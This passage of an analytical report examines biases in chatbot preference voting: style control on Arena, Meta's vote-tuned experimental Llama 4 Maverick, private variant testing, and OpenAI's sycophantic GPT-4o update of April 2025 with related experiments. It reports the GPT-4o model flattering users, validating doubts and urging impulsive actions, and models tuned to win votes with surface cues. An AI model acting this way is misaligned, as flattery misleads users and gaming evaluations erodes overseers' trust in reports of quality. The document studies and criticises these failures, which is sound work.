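The rating method *Polyrating* also extends Bradley–Terry with terms for features of the answers. Dekoninck and colleagues applied it to a public subset of Arena votes and estimated that length was worth 41 points with human judges. Their regression used the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length adds the same number of points. It also included the answers' position, formality, sentiment, repetitiveness and readability, but not their formatting.

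The figures of 41 and 43 points measure different things. The 41 points are the advantage at the average gap in length, where one answer is about twice as long as the other. If length differences follow a bell curve, the average gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, for which the LMSYS weight gives 35 points. The estimates of 41 and 35 points are fairly close, considering that they treat length differently and control for different features.

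The comparison also assumes that a rating point means the same thing in both. The formula printed in *Polyrating* uses e where the Elo formula uses 10, and on that scale a model with a 41-point lead would win only 53% of votes. However, the ratings it reports for leading models are similar to Arena's, so this is probably a notation error.

Dekoninck and colleagues used a separate dataset to measure length bias in LLM judges. Per doubling of length, the weights come to 76 points for LLM judges and 39 for people. The average advantage from length was 48 points for LLM judges, only slightly more than for people, because the answers in that dataset differed less in length. The questions and models also differed between the datasets, so some of the gap in the per-doubling weights may not come from the judges.

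### Tone, emoji and waiting time

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, sorted the chatbots' side of each conversation into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests for insults, such as "Roast me".

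With the new terms in the regression, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. The win rates by tone do not control for which model wrote the answer, so cheerful answers may have won partly because strong models wrote more of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated model strength at the same time and found a smaller effect. The average gap in sentiment between two answers was worth about 8 points with human judges and had no measurable effect with LLM judges.

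Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard built into a chat application. The application sometimes shows users two unlabelled answers during a conversation, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. The rest were ties. These are raw win rates, so they include any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that write short ones.

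Scale AI controls for length, formatting, loading time and which model the user was already talking to. It measures the difference in length between two answers in tokens, not as a share of their total length, so it treats a gap between 100 and 2,100 tokens the same as one between 4,000 and 6,000. The style controls moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that its regression may have missed another explanation. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from second to fourth, and the version that reasons at length before answering from second to seventh. The wait itself doesn't help the user, but reasoning during it may improve the answer. In Scale AI's data, the Claude versions with extended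 reasoning did better than the ordinary ones on difficult requests. Controlling for loading time therefore risks penalising these models for reasoning that improves their answers.

### Arena's method in 2026

Style control has since become the default view of Arena's text ranking. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, labels the October 2026 table "style control, default view". The search ranking is an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently and Arena wanted to study those effects first.

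Arena added two more corrections in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is easy to justify because an answer is no better for being on the left. The company correction is harder to justify, since a company's models may be better at continuing each other's conversations. In 2025, LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model.

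In July 2025, LMArena also charted the style weights over time and described them as fairly stable, so the 2024 estimates were probably still a reasonable guide then. The changelog gives no new values for 2026.

Other changes deal with random error. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Like an attention check, this removes arbitrary votes but may miss those of attentive voters who favour length. Arena now also reports a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the confidence intervals of all the scores. These intervals do not reflect uncertainty about whether to control for style, which alone moved Grok-2-mini by 12 places.

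### Whether longer answers deserve their votes

LMSYS explains the purpose of style control with two imaginary models. One gives accurate but terse answers, and the other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery and well-formatted ones. If voters ranked the second model higher, the ranking would mislead a developer who needs correct answers. Style is also easier to change than knowledge, since a user can ask a model for a longer answer or a bulleted list.

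Zilinskas and colleagues also objected that an answer may be long because it says more. If voters choose it for that reason, the regression still attributes part of the win to length, and the correction then deducts points from models that give full answers. LMSYS acknowledges this problem in its observational analysis, naming a positive correlation between length and substantive quality as a possible unobserved confounder, a factor that affects the result but is missing from the regression. Its example is a model whose step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better.

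The length weight would not be distorted merely because better models write longer answers, as a simpler version of the objection holds, since the regression also estimates each model's strength. If a strong model always wrote twice as much as a weak one, its strength could account for its wins. The regression estimates the length weight mainly from cases in which a model writes more or less than usual compared with its opponent. But a model's answers also vary in quality. If a model writes more on the questions where it has more to say, the length weight will include some of the value of that extra content. A model that rambles when it doesn't know the answer would have the opposite effect, making length look less attractive to voters than it is.

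In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality by looking at evenly matched models. He used about 98,000 votes from a dataset that LMArena released in 2025 and predicted the winner from 11 simple features, such as word count, bold text and the number of paragraphs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, his predictions scored 0.656 over all the votes. When the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the score fell to 0.585, while predictions based on which models were competing scored 0.53. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner among evenly matched models, including those at the top of the leaderboard.

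That goes well beyond the evidence. A score of 0.585 is closer to chance than to a reliable prediction. Liu had selected pairs of models with nearly equal win rates, so knowing which models were competing was bound to help little. Two equally strong models can also give answers of different quality to the same question, and the features may have helped identify the better answer. His most useful result is that the weight of word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in the close contests. This suggests that much of the raw association between length and winning comes from stronger models writing more, which is a good reason to estimate strength and style together.

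The dispute also depends on the task, because a single length weight averages over requests where detail is valuable and requests where one sentence would do. If a model writes long answers only when users need them, the average weight will deduct too much from its score, and it will deduct too little from the score of a model that pads simple answers. Arena's decision to suspend style control for search shows that weights from one kind of request can't safely be applied to another. A single weight also misses differences like the one on Compar:IA, where extra length mattered more for short answers.

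Without better evidence, a reader can treat the uncorrected and corrected scores as two ends of a range. In the example of two models that split their contests evenly, the one with longer answers scores the same as its rival without the correction and 43 points lower with it. If half of the length weight reflects useful content, that model should score about 22 points lower than its rival. The range is approximate because the weight may be wrong, but it shows which conclusions depend on the correction. ChatGPT-4o ranked first in 2024 with or without style control, whereas Grok-2-mini was in the top ten only without it.

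Neither score measures accuracy, since controlling for length does not help voters find false claims. Style control also cannot correct for private testing, in which a developer tests undisclosed models on the site and publishes only selected scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates this practice.

### What randomising style would add

In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting, but its sentiment analysis the following year was still observational. Changing the style of randomly chosen answers would deal with the unobserved confounders, as it would in the test of irrelevant citations proposed earlier.

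Formatting is easier to test than length because the site could remove the headers, bold text and list markers from one randomly chosen answer in each pair without changing the wording. If the regression's formatting estimate is correct, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in all three features should win about 52% of votes. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require roughly 5,700 votes, excluding ties. An effect the size of the length estimate, 56%, would require only about 500.

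Length is harder to randomise because extra words usually add content. Two experiments together could separate the effects of length and content. To measure the effect of length alone, the site would pad a randomly chosen answer with sentences that repeat what it already says. To measure the combined effect of length and content, it would instruct a randomly chosen model to write a fuller answer. If padded answers won half their contests and fuller answers won 56%, voters would be rewarding the content, and the correction for length would be removing credit for real merit. If both won 56%, length alone would explain the advantage.

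Repetition in a padded answer can annoy readers in a way that a naturally long answer does not, so a result of 50% might hide a preference for length that the repetition had cancelled out. The test would also give users deliberately worse answers to real questions, so the site would probably need to limit it to people who had agreed to take part.

Even if voters prefer longer answers for their content, that content may not be true. Experts would have to check the added claims in a sample of longer answers to find out whether they are accurate enough to justify the votes.

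## A model tuned to win votes: Llama 4 Maverick

Developers who know that voters favour long, well-formatted answers can train a model to write them. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta released a different version. The episode added to a wider dispute about developers' private testing of unreleased models on the site.

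### From second place to 32nd

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on a Saturday in early April. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Maverick quickly took second place on the site, then called LMArena. Its score of 1417 put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta highlighted the result in its press release.

Anyone could download the released model, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts. The explanation was in Meta's announcement, which credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, admits in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he overlooked those words. He told The Verge that the score was worthless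 to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

LMArena responded two days after the release by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the users' requests, both answers and the votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. LMArena also promised to tighten its policies and test the released version. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

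A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark test sets. He said the uneven quality users reported arose because services were still setting up the models. Such problems may have lost the released version some votes, but they would not explain why the experimental version used so many emoji.

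### What the published battles show

The Decoder found that, in LMArena battles against other models, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. LMArena had not yet added the released Maverick, so the contrast between the two versions comes from users' impressions, not from a count of words or emoji in answers to the same requests.

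Style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, and the later correction for emoji and tone also lowered its rank. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from the friendlier tone, better content or features the regression did not include. The comparison is rough because The Decoder does not specify whether the 32nd-place ranking used style control.

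The battles do not show which version was more accurate, because LMArena published no expert reference labels with the votes. Training a model on human approval can make hurried evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers, but it can also improve its answers. Experts would need to check both versions' answers to the same requests to find out what happened here.

The released version has also been tested on questions with fixed correct answers. In *Llama 4 Maverick*, the research organisation Epoch AI ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, in the top 15%, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its 32nd place on LMArena, which had ranked about 240 models since the start of 2024, was in the top 13%. The two lists contain different models, but comparing them gives no sign that voters badly underrated the released version.

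Weaknesses with very long texts would not show up in Chatbot Arena votes, because the site limited requests to 12,000 characters, which is only a few thousand tokens of English. In a story comprehension test that The Decoder describes, the released Maverick scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How tuning and luck raise a score

Tuning changes a model's answers to suit the people who judge them. Suppose that, among ordinary models, detailed answers are right 80% of the time and brief ones 60%. A hurried voter who picks the detailed answer will do fairly well. Now suppose a developer trains a model that is right 60% of the time to write every answer in the detailed style. The model wins votes for its detail but is still right 60% of the time. Detail has become a worse guide to accuracy, and voters have no way of knowing that. This is an example of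 Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

More votes would not remove the advantage, because new voters bring the same preference.

Luck can raise a published score even if every variant is equally good. Random error pushes some variants' scores above their true values and others below, and a developer who picks the highest score will usually pick a lucky one. With 27 equally good variants, the best score is expected to be about 2 standard errors too high. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a standard error of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes, so the best score would be about 13 points too high. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

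| Equally good variants | Expected excess, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Luck of this size is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two Mavericks, which were 30 places apart on the leaderboard. In 2024, about 50 points separated the first model from the tenth, so 13 points would have moved a model two or three places near the top.

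### Private testing before the launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came from researchers at Cohere, several universities and other institutions. Cohere had a stake in the matter because it develops language models that compete on the leaderboard. The study began after Cohere's staff noticed that one of their models seemed to appear in few battles.

LMArena leaves private models out of the data it releases, so the researchers collected their own. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that started 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. A smaller search of the site's ranking for image tasks found another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. These attributions are approximate because models can misidentify themselves, and 14 private models remained unidentified. The search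 also took place during the run-up to Llama 4, so it may exaggerate how much more Meta normally tests than other companies do.

The researchers did not have the private variants' scores, so it is unknown whether the experimental Maverick scored highest of the 27 or how much it gained from selection.

The researchers entered Cohere's own models to measure the effect of selection. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly more than two standard errors of the difference, which suggests that voters preferred one version to the other.

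Entering more variants also brings in more data, because a developer that runs its own model receives the requests users send to it. These requests help predict later ones, since 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test the value of such data, the researchers trained one small model on three mixtures, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%.

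Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed about the same (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). The researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. But a model can learn to explain things better without learning more facts, and MMLU would not detect that. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model win on requests like Arena's, but not how much of the improvement is style.

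### What LMArena's reply answers

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* is most convincing on the size of the luck effect, which it estimates at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that runs high, and the table above gives 14. All three are far below the 100 points for 10 variants in the paper's summary of its findings. The paper's main text and appendix give a different figure from the summary, about 50 points for 20 variants.

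That figure of 50 assumes that the variants really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's objections, argues that the simulation behind it mixes luck with real differences in strength. This is a fair criticism. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value the researchers use as an example. After 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 would be expected to score about 42 points above the average variant, with only about 4 of those points coming from luck and the other 38 from a real ability to win votes.

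LMArena also points out that the boost from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the winner of 27 equally good variants collects another 3,000 votes after its release, the expected excess in its score drops from 13 points to about 6. This correction happens only if the released model is the one that won the private test.

In comments reported by The Logic, LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find the variant "our community likes best" and does not bias the leaderboard. That is reasonable if the leaderboard is only meant to record people's preferences. But if the variants differ mainly in length or cheerfulness, picking the winner is another way of tuning for voters, and those 38 points may not reflect any gain in accuracy.

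LMArena's statement that it publishes scores only for publicly available models does not address the complaint about selection either, because leaving out the unreleased variants hides the lower scores. Someone who sees a single published score cannot tell whether the developer tested one variant or 27. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Maverick's ranking, since the public could not download the version in second place.

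Both sides have a point about equal access. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, that it had tested nine for Cohere, and that its policy on unreleased models dates from March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

The dispute about data arose partly because the two sides defined open models differently. The researchers estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data, and LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%. The researchers had counted models with downloadable weights and more restrictive licences separately, at 29.7%. Together their two figures come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

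LMArena is right that the training experiment used an LLM judge and a fixed set of requests, so the doubled win rate does not translate directly into votes. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. Training a model on Arena data could weaken that correlation, for the same reason that tuning a model to produce a surface cue makes the cue a less reliable sign of quality.

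### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated 30 April 2026), addresses what went wrong in the Maverick case. A developer can still have a model listed shortly before its release, but must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. When a model has been tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release, which limits the effect of luck on the score.

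Arena has not adopted the two main recommendations of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Arena also lets a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The same public model may therefore sound different on the leaderboard than it does with another prompt.

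When Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) recalled the Llama 4 episode and made its assessment of the new model conditional on independent tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That goes further than the study, which did not test persuasiveness or compare votes with expert judgements of accuracy.

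The new rules ensure that the public can use the model that earned the score, but they do not restrict tuning models to win votes. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick to everyone, the rules would have allowed its second-place ranking.

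## User approval and the GPT-4o launch of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too much. OpenAI had used user feedback both to train the update and to decide it was ready for release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes the evidence the company had and why it launched the update.

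Agreement is a surface cue, like length or a confident tone. Users can tell immediately whether an answer agrees with them, but they need more thought to work out whether it should. Agreement is harder to spot in a set of answers than length or bold text because it depends on who is asking. For example, a sycophantic model may tell each of two people in a dispute that the other is at fault.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

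OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

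Before a launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Separate safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". None of the formal evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the launch review.

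The last step was an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who keep the current one. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike. OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and results on the fixed test questions were generally good.

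Some expert testers were concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it launched the update because of the users' approval.

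The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt as a quick remedy, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that the launch had been "the wrong call".

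### Why the A/B test could not catch the error

Here, agreement is the cue in the earlier equation for comparing two systems. Suppose an update lowers the true quality of a model's advice by 0.1 points on a five-point scale but makes the answers agreeable enough to add 0.3 points to their ratings. Users will rate the new version 0.2 points higher. Random assignment or a larger test won't remove the added 0.3 points, because users in both groups like agreement.

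If users give more thumbs up to agreeable answers, rewarding the model for thumbs up makes it more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in a test that counts thumbs up. To catch this mistake, OpenAI needed a measure that gave no credit for agreement, such as expert judgements of whether the model's advice was sound.

The training signal came from old conversations, and the A/B test used new ones. If training had only fitted the model to chance patterns in the old data, users in the test would probably not have preferred the result. Their approval was therefore good evidence that people liked the update, but it couldn't show whether they liked it for its advice or for its flattery.

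It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified it and that memory made it worse in some cases. Training the same update with and without the thumbs signal would measure the signal's effect directly. But whatever the cause, the A/B test was weak because users who enjoyed being agreed with would have rated the model well.

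### How people rate an answer that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how people respond to agreeable advice. Their 2026 version in *Science*, under the same title, added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 American participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's original reply or a critical reply that GPT-4o had written in the same style, using the arguments from the forum's verdict.

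In the remaining experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got agreeable replies and people who got critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

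| Experiment | Participants | Quality of reply | Would use again | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, but afterwards they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, they also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of these messages apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

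The 95% confidence interval for the quality difference in the live chats was 0.27 to 0.66 points. Its width implies that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If so, a random user of the agreeable model would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical model about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. An A/B test with about 150 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Two versions of GPT-4o would differ less than these two extremes, but A/B tests can use far more people.

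Warmth does not explain why people prefer replies that endorse what they have done. In one experiment, half of the replies were written in the tone of a close friend and the rest in a neutral tone. The difference had no significant effect on quality ratings or on how strongly participants felt they were in the right. This may be relevant to the GPT-4o launch, where some testers were concerned about tone, because a model can endorse whatever a user has done while keeping a neutral tone.

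Users may also fail to recognise sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the live chats used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeable model as for the critical one. Asking users whether an answer was balanced would therefore be a weak test of sycophancy.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much people reward agreement compared with a fair answer. Part of the 0.46 points may come from dislike of a model told to find fault. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval. The live chats also had no reference label showing who was in the right. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and for them the agreeable model gave the better advice. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence on this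 point because outsiders had judged them, although those outsiders were all members of one online forum.

An A/B test compares an update with the current version, so it can miss sycophancy that both versions share. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which forum users had found the poster at fault, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, before the April update.

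### Expectations, confidence and the model's name

A user's approval may also depend on things outside the answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested whether people's impressions of a model follow its performance or what they had heard about it. Each of 162 crowd workers saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores, then used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The page accurately described the model they used for a third of the workers, described a stronger model from the same company for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

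Participants then worked with the model on an image, a message to an employer and a set of humorous acronyms. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale, and how intelligent it seemed on a seven-point scale.

The descriptions changed people's impressions before they had typed anything. Those who expected a stronger model gave average ratings of 4.21 for usefulness and 5.46 for intelligence, compared with 3.96 and 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but did not disappear. GPT-5 scored the finished work higher when the model was actually stronger, but its scores did not differ significantly with the description.

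The researchers next examined which factors were associated with changes in each person's impression. The table shows standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that, for people who scored one standard deviation higher on the predictor, the change in impression was half a standard deviation more favourable.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
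| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. With 162 people, the data can't rule out a true association of about 0.26 for the intelligence rating, though that would still be well below the coefficient for expectations. GPT-5's quality scores distinguished the stronger models from the weaker ones but matched human ratings only loosely, and errors in measuring quality would also weaken the observed association.

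The strong result for expectations is partly due to the question itself, because someone who says that a model exceeded their expectations has nearly said that their opinion of it went up. The study also measured the change in people's impressions, not their final ratings. Someone who correctly expects an excellent model may rate it highly before and after, so the study would record no change despite the model's quality. The study therefore shows that people revise their opinions by comparing a model with what they expected, but not that quality has no effect on their final ratings.

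It also measured general impressions after a session, whereas a thumbs up usually follows a single answer. The researchers extend their conclusion to preference data such as Chatbot Arena's, but people vote there without seeing the models' names, which removes most of the effect of reputation unless they can recognise a model from its writing. For ratings of a named product, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* recommends either hiding the model's identity or asking users what they expect and adjusting the ratings for it.

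In the labelling experiment by Cheng and colleagues, AI wrote every reply, but each was labelled as human or AI. People rated the quality of replies labelled human 0.64 points higher, which is a direct estimate of the label's effect. Hiding the source would remove that advantage but not the advantage of agreement, which is in the text itself.

Hiding the version from users would not have fixed OpenAI's A/B test, because they could still have seen that an answer agreed with them. Both groups were using ChatGPT, and random assignment should already have balanced their expectations. OpenAI had also not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

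Usage patterns are also an imperfect measure, because a company that counts messages might mistake frustration for enthusiasm. In the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model than the one they were using sent the most messages, with the shortest gaps between them. The researchers think these people were repeatedly asking for something the model could not deliver.

### When expert testers and users disagree

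OpenAI's choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers had not identified a specific fault, and people who work closely with a model may object to any change in its style. If a company held back every update that someone found slightly odd, it would release very few. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of testers who had doubts or the size of the users' preference, so outsiders can't judge how lopsided the disagreement was.

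An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh A/B tests and testers' unease as evidence. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Users prefer the new version for 90% of sycophantic updates, because they like agreement, and for 70% of sound ones. A favourable A/B test then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones. If their unease is independent of the A/B result within each group, it raises the chance further, from 12.5% to 30%.

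On these numbers the update is still more likely to be sound, so the testers' unease would easily justify a few days' delay to find out what they had noticed, but not abandoning the update. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, or had people read a random sample of A/B test conversations they had not taken part in. It could also have described the same dispute to the model from each side. If the model had told each person that the other was entirely to blame, at least one answer would have been wrong.

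The good results on fixed test questions should not have counted for much in this decision, because none of the questions tested for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that when the company's tests of whether a model behaves as intended find no failures, this does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

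In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of the problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

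Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described how the company had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the main model's answers showed sycophancy 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

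This corrects a central flaw of the April test, because OpenAI used the A/B groups to count cases of flattery instead of relying on users' approval. However, the system card does not specify whether OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and in the tests. If it did, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detects, and the tests would have missed the rest. Independent experts could check this by labelling a sample of answers that the method had passed.

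Later documents focus on users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, for which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), from November, confirms that tests for mental health and emotional reliance had become part of pre-launch review. The table converts that addendum's scores for GPT-5.1 Instant into the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policy, on conversations the company had chosen to be difficult.

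| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

OpenAI calls the changes between the October version and GPT-5.1 slight regressions. Scores fell by only a few points, but failures on mental health roughly doubled and those on emotional reliance nearly quadrupled. In early A/B measurements, emotional reliance also seemed to increase and answers on mental health seemed to improve slightly, but both results had low statistical confidence because such answers are rare and the tests were small. OpenAI released the model despite the lower scores, which were still far better than the August version's, and said it would keep investigating.

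The November document has no separate score for sycophancy. Emotional reliance is related but different, since a model can wrongly take a user's side in a quarrel without encouraging the user to become attached to it. The figures therefore can't show whether GPT-5.1 kept the improvement that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.

By April 2026 OpenAI was testing longer exchanges. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes conversations with simulated users who react to what the model writes, in which graders check every answer instead of only the last. Checking every answer suits a fault that may build up as a user and a model encourage each other. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release, which resembles the early testing by volunteers it had promised.

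Less public evidence shows whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches because of testers' impressions. System cards report measurements, but not testers' impressions or how much their doubts affected launch decisions. They also describe models that OpenAI released, so they are unlikely to reveal launches it blocked.

### What users notice that experts miss

The GPT-4o episode also supports using feedback from users. OpenAI's formal tests missed the problem and its experts only sensed it, but it became clear after two days of monitoring the full release, including user feedback. OpenAI does not say which signals were decisive. Unlike an average of thumbs ratings, a written complaint can describe what a model did. People who see someone else's conversation may also notice flattery that pleased its recipient.

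Users also bring requests that experts do not think of. OpenAI admits that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier. A few testers who try a model for a week may never ask it whether to leave a partner or stop taking a medicine. The company also points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

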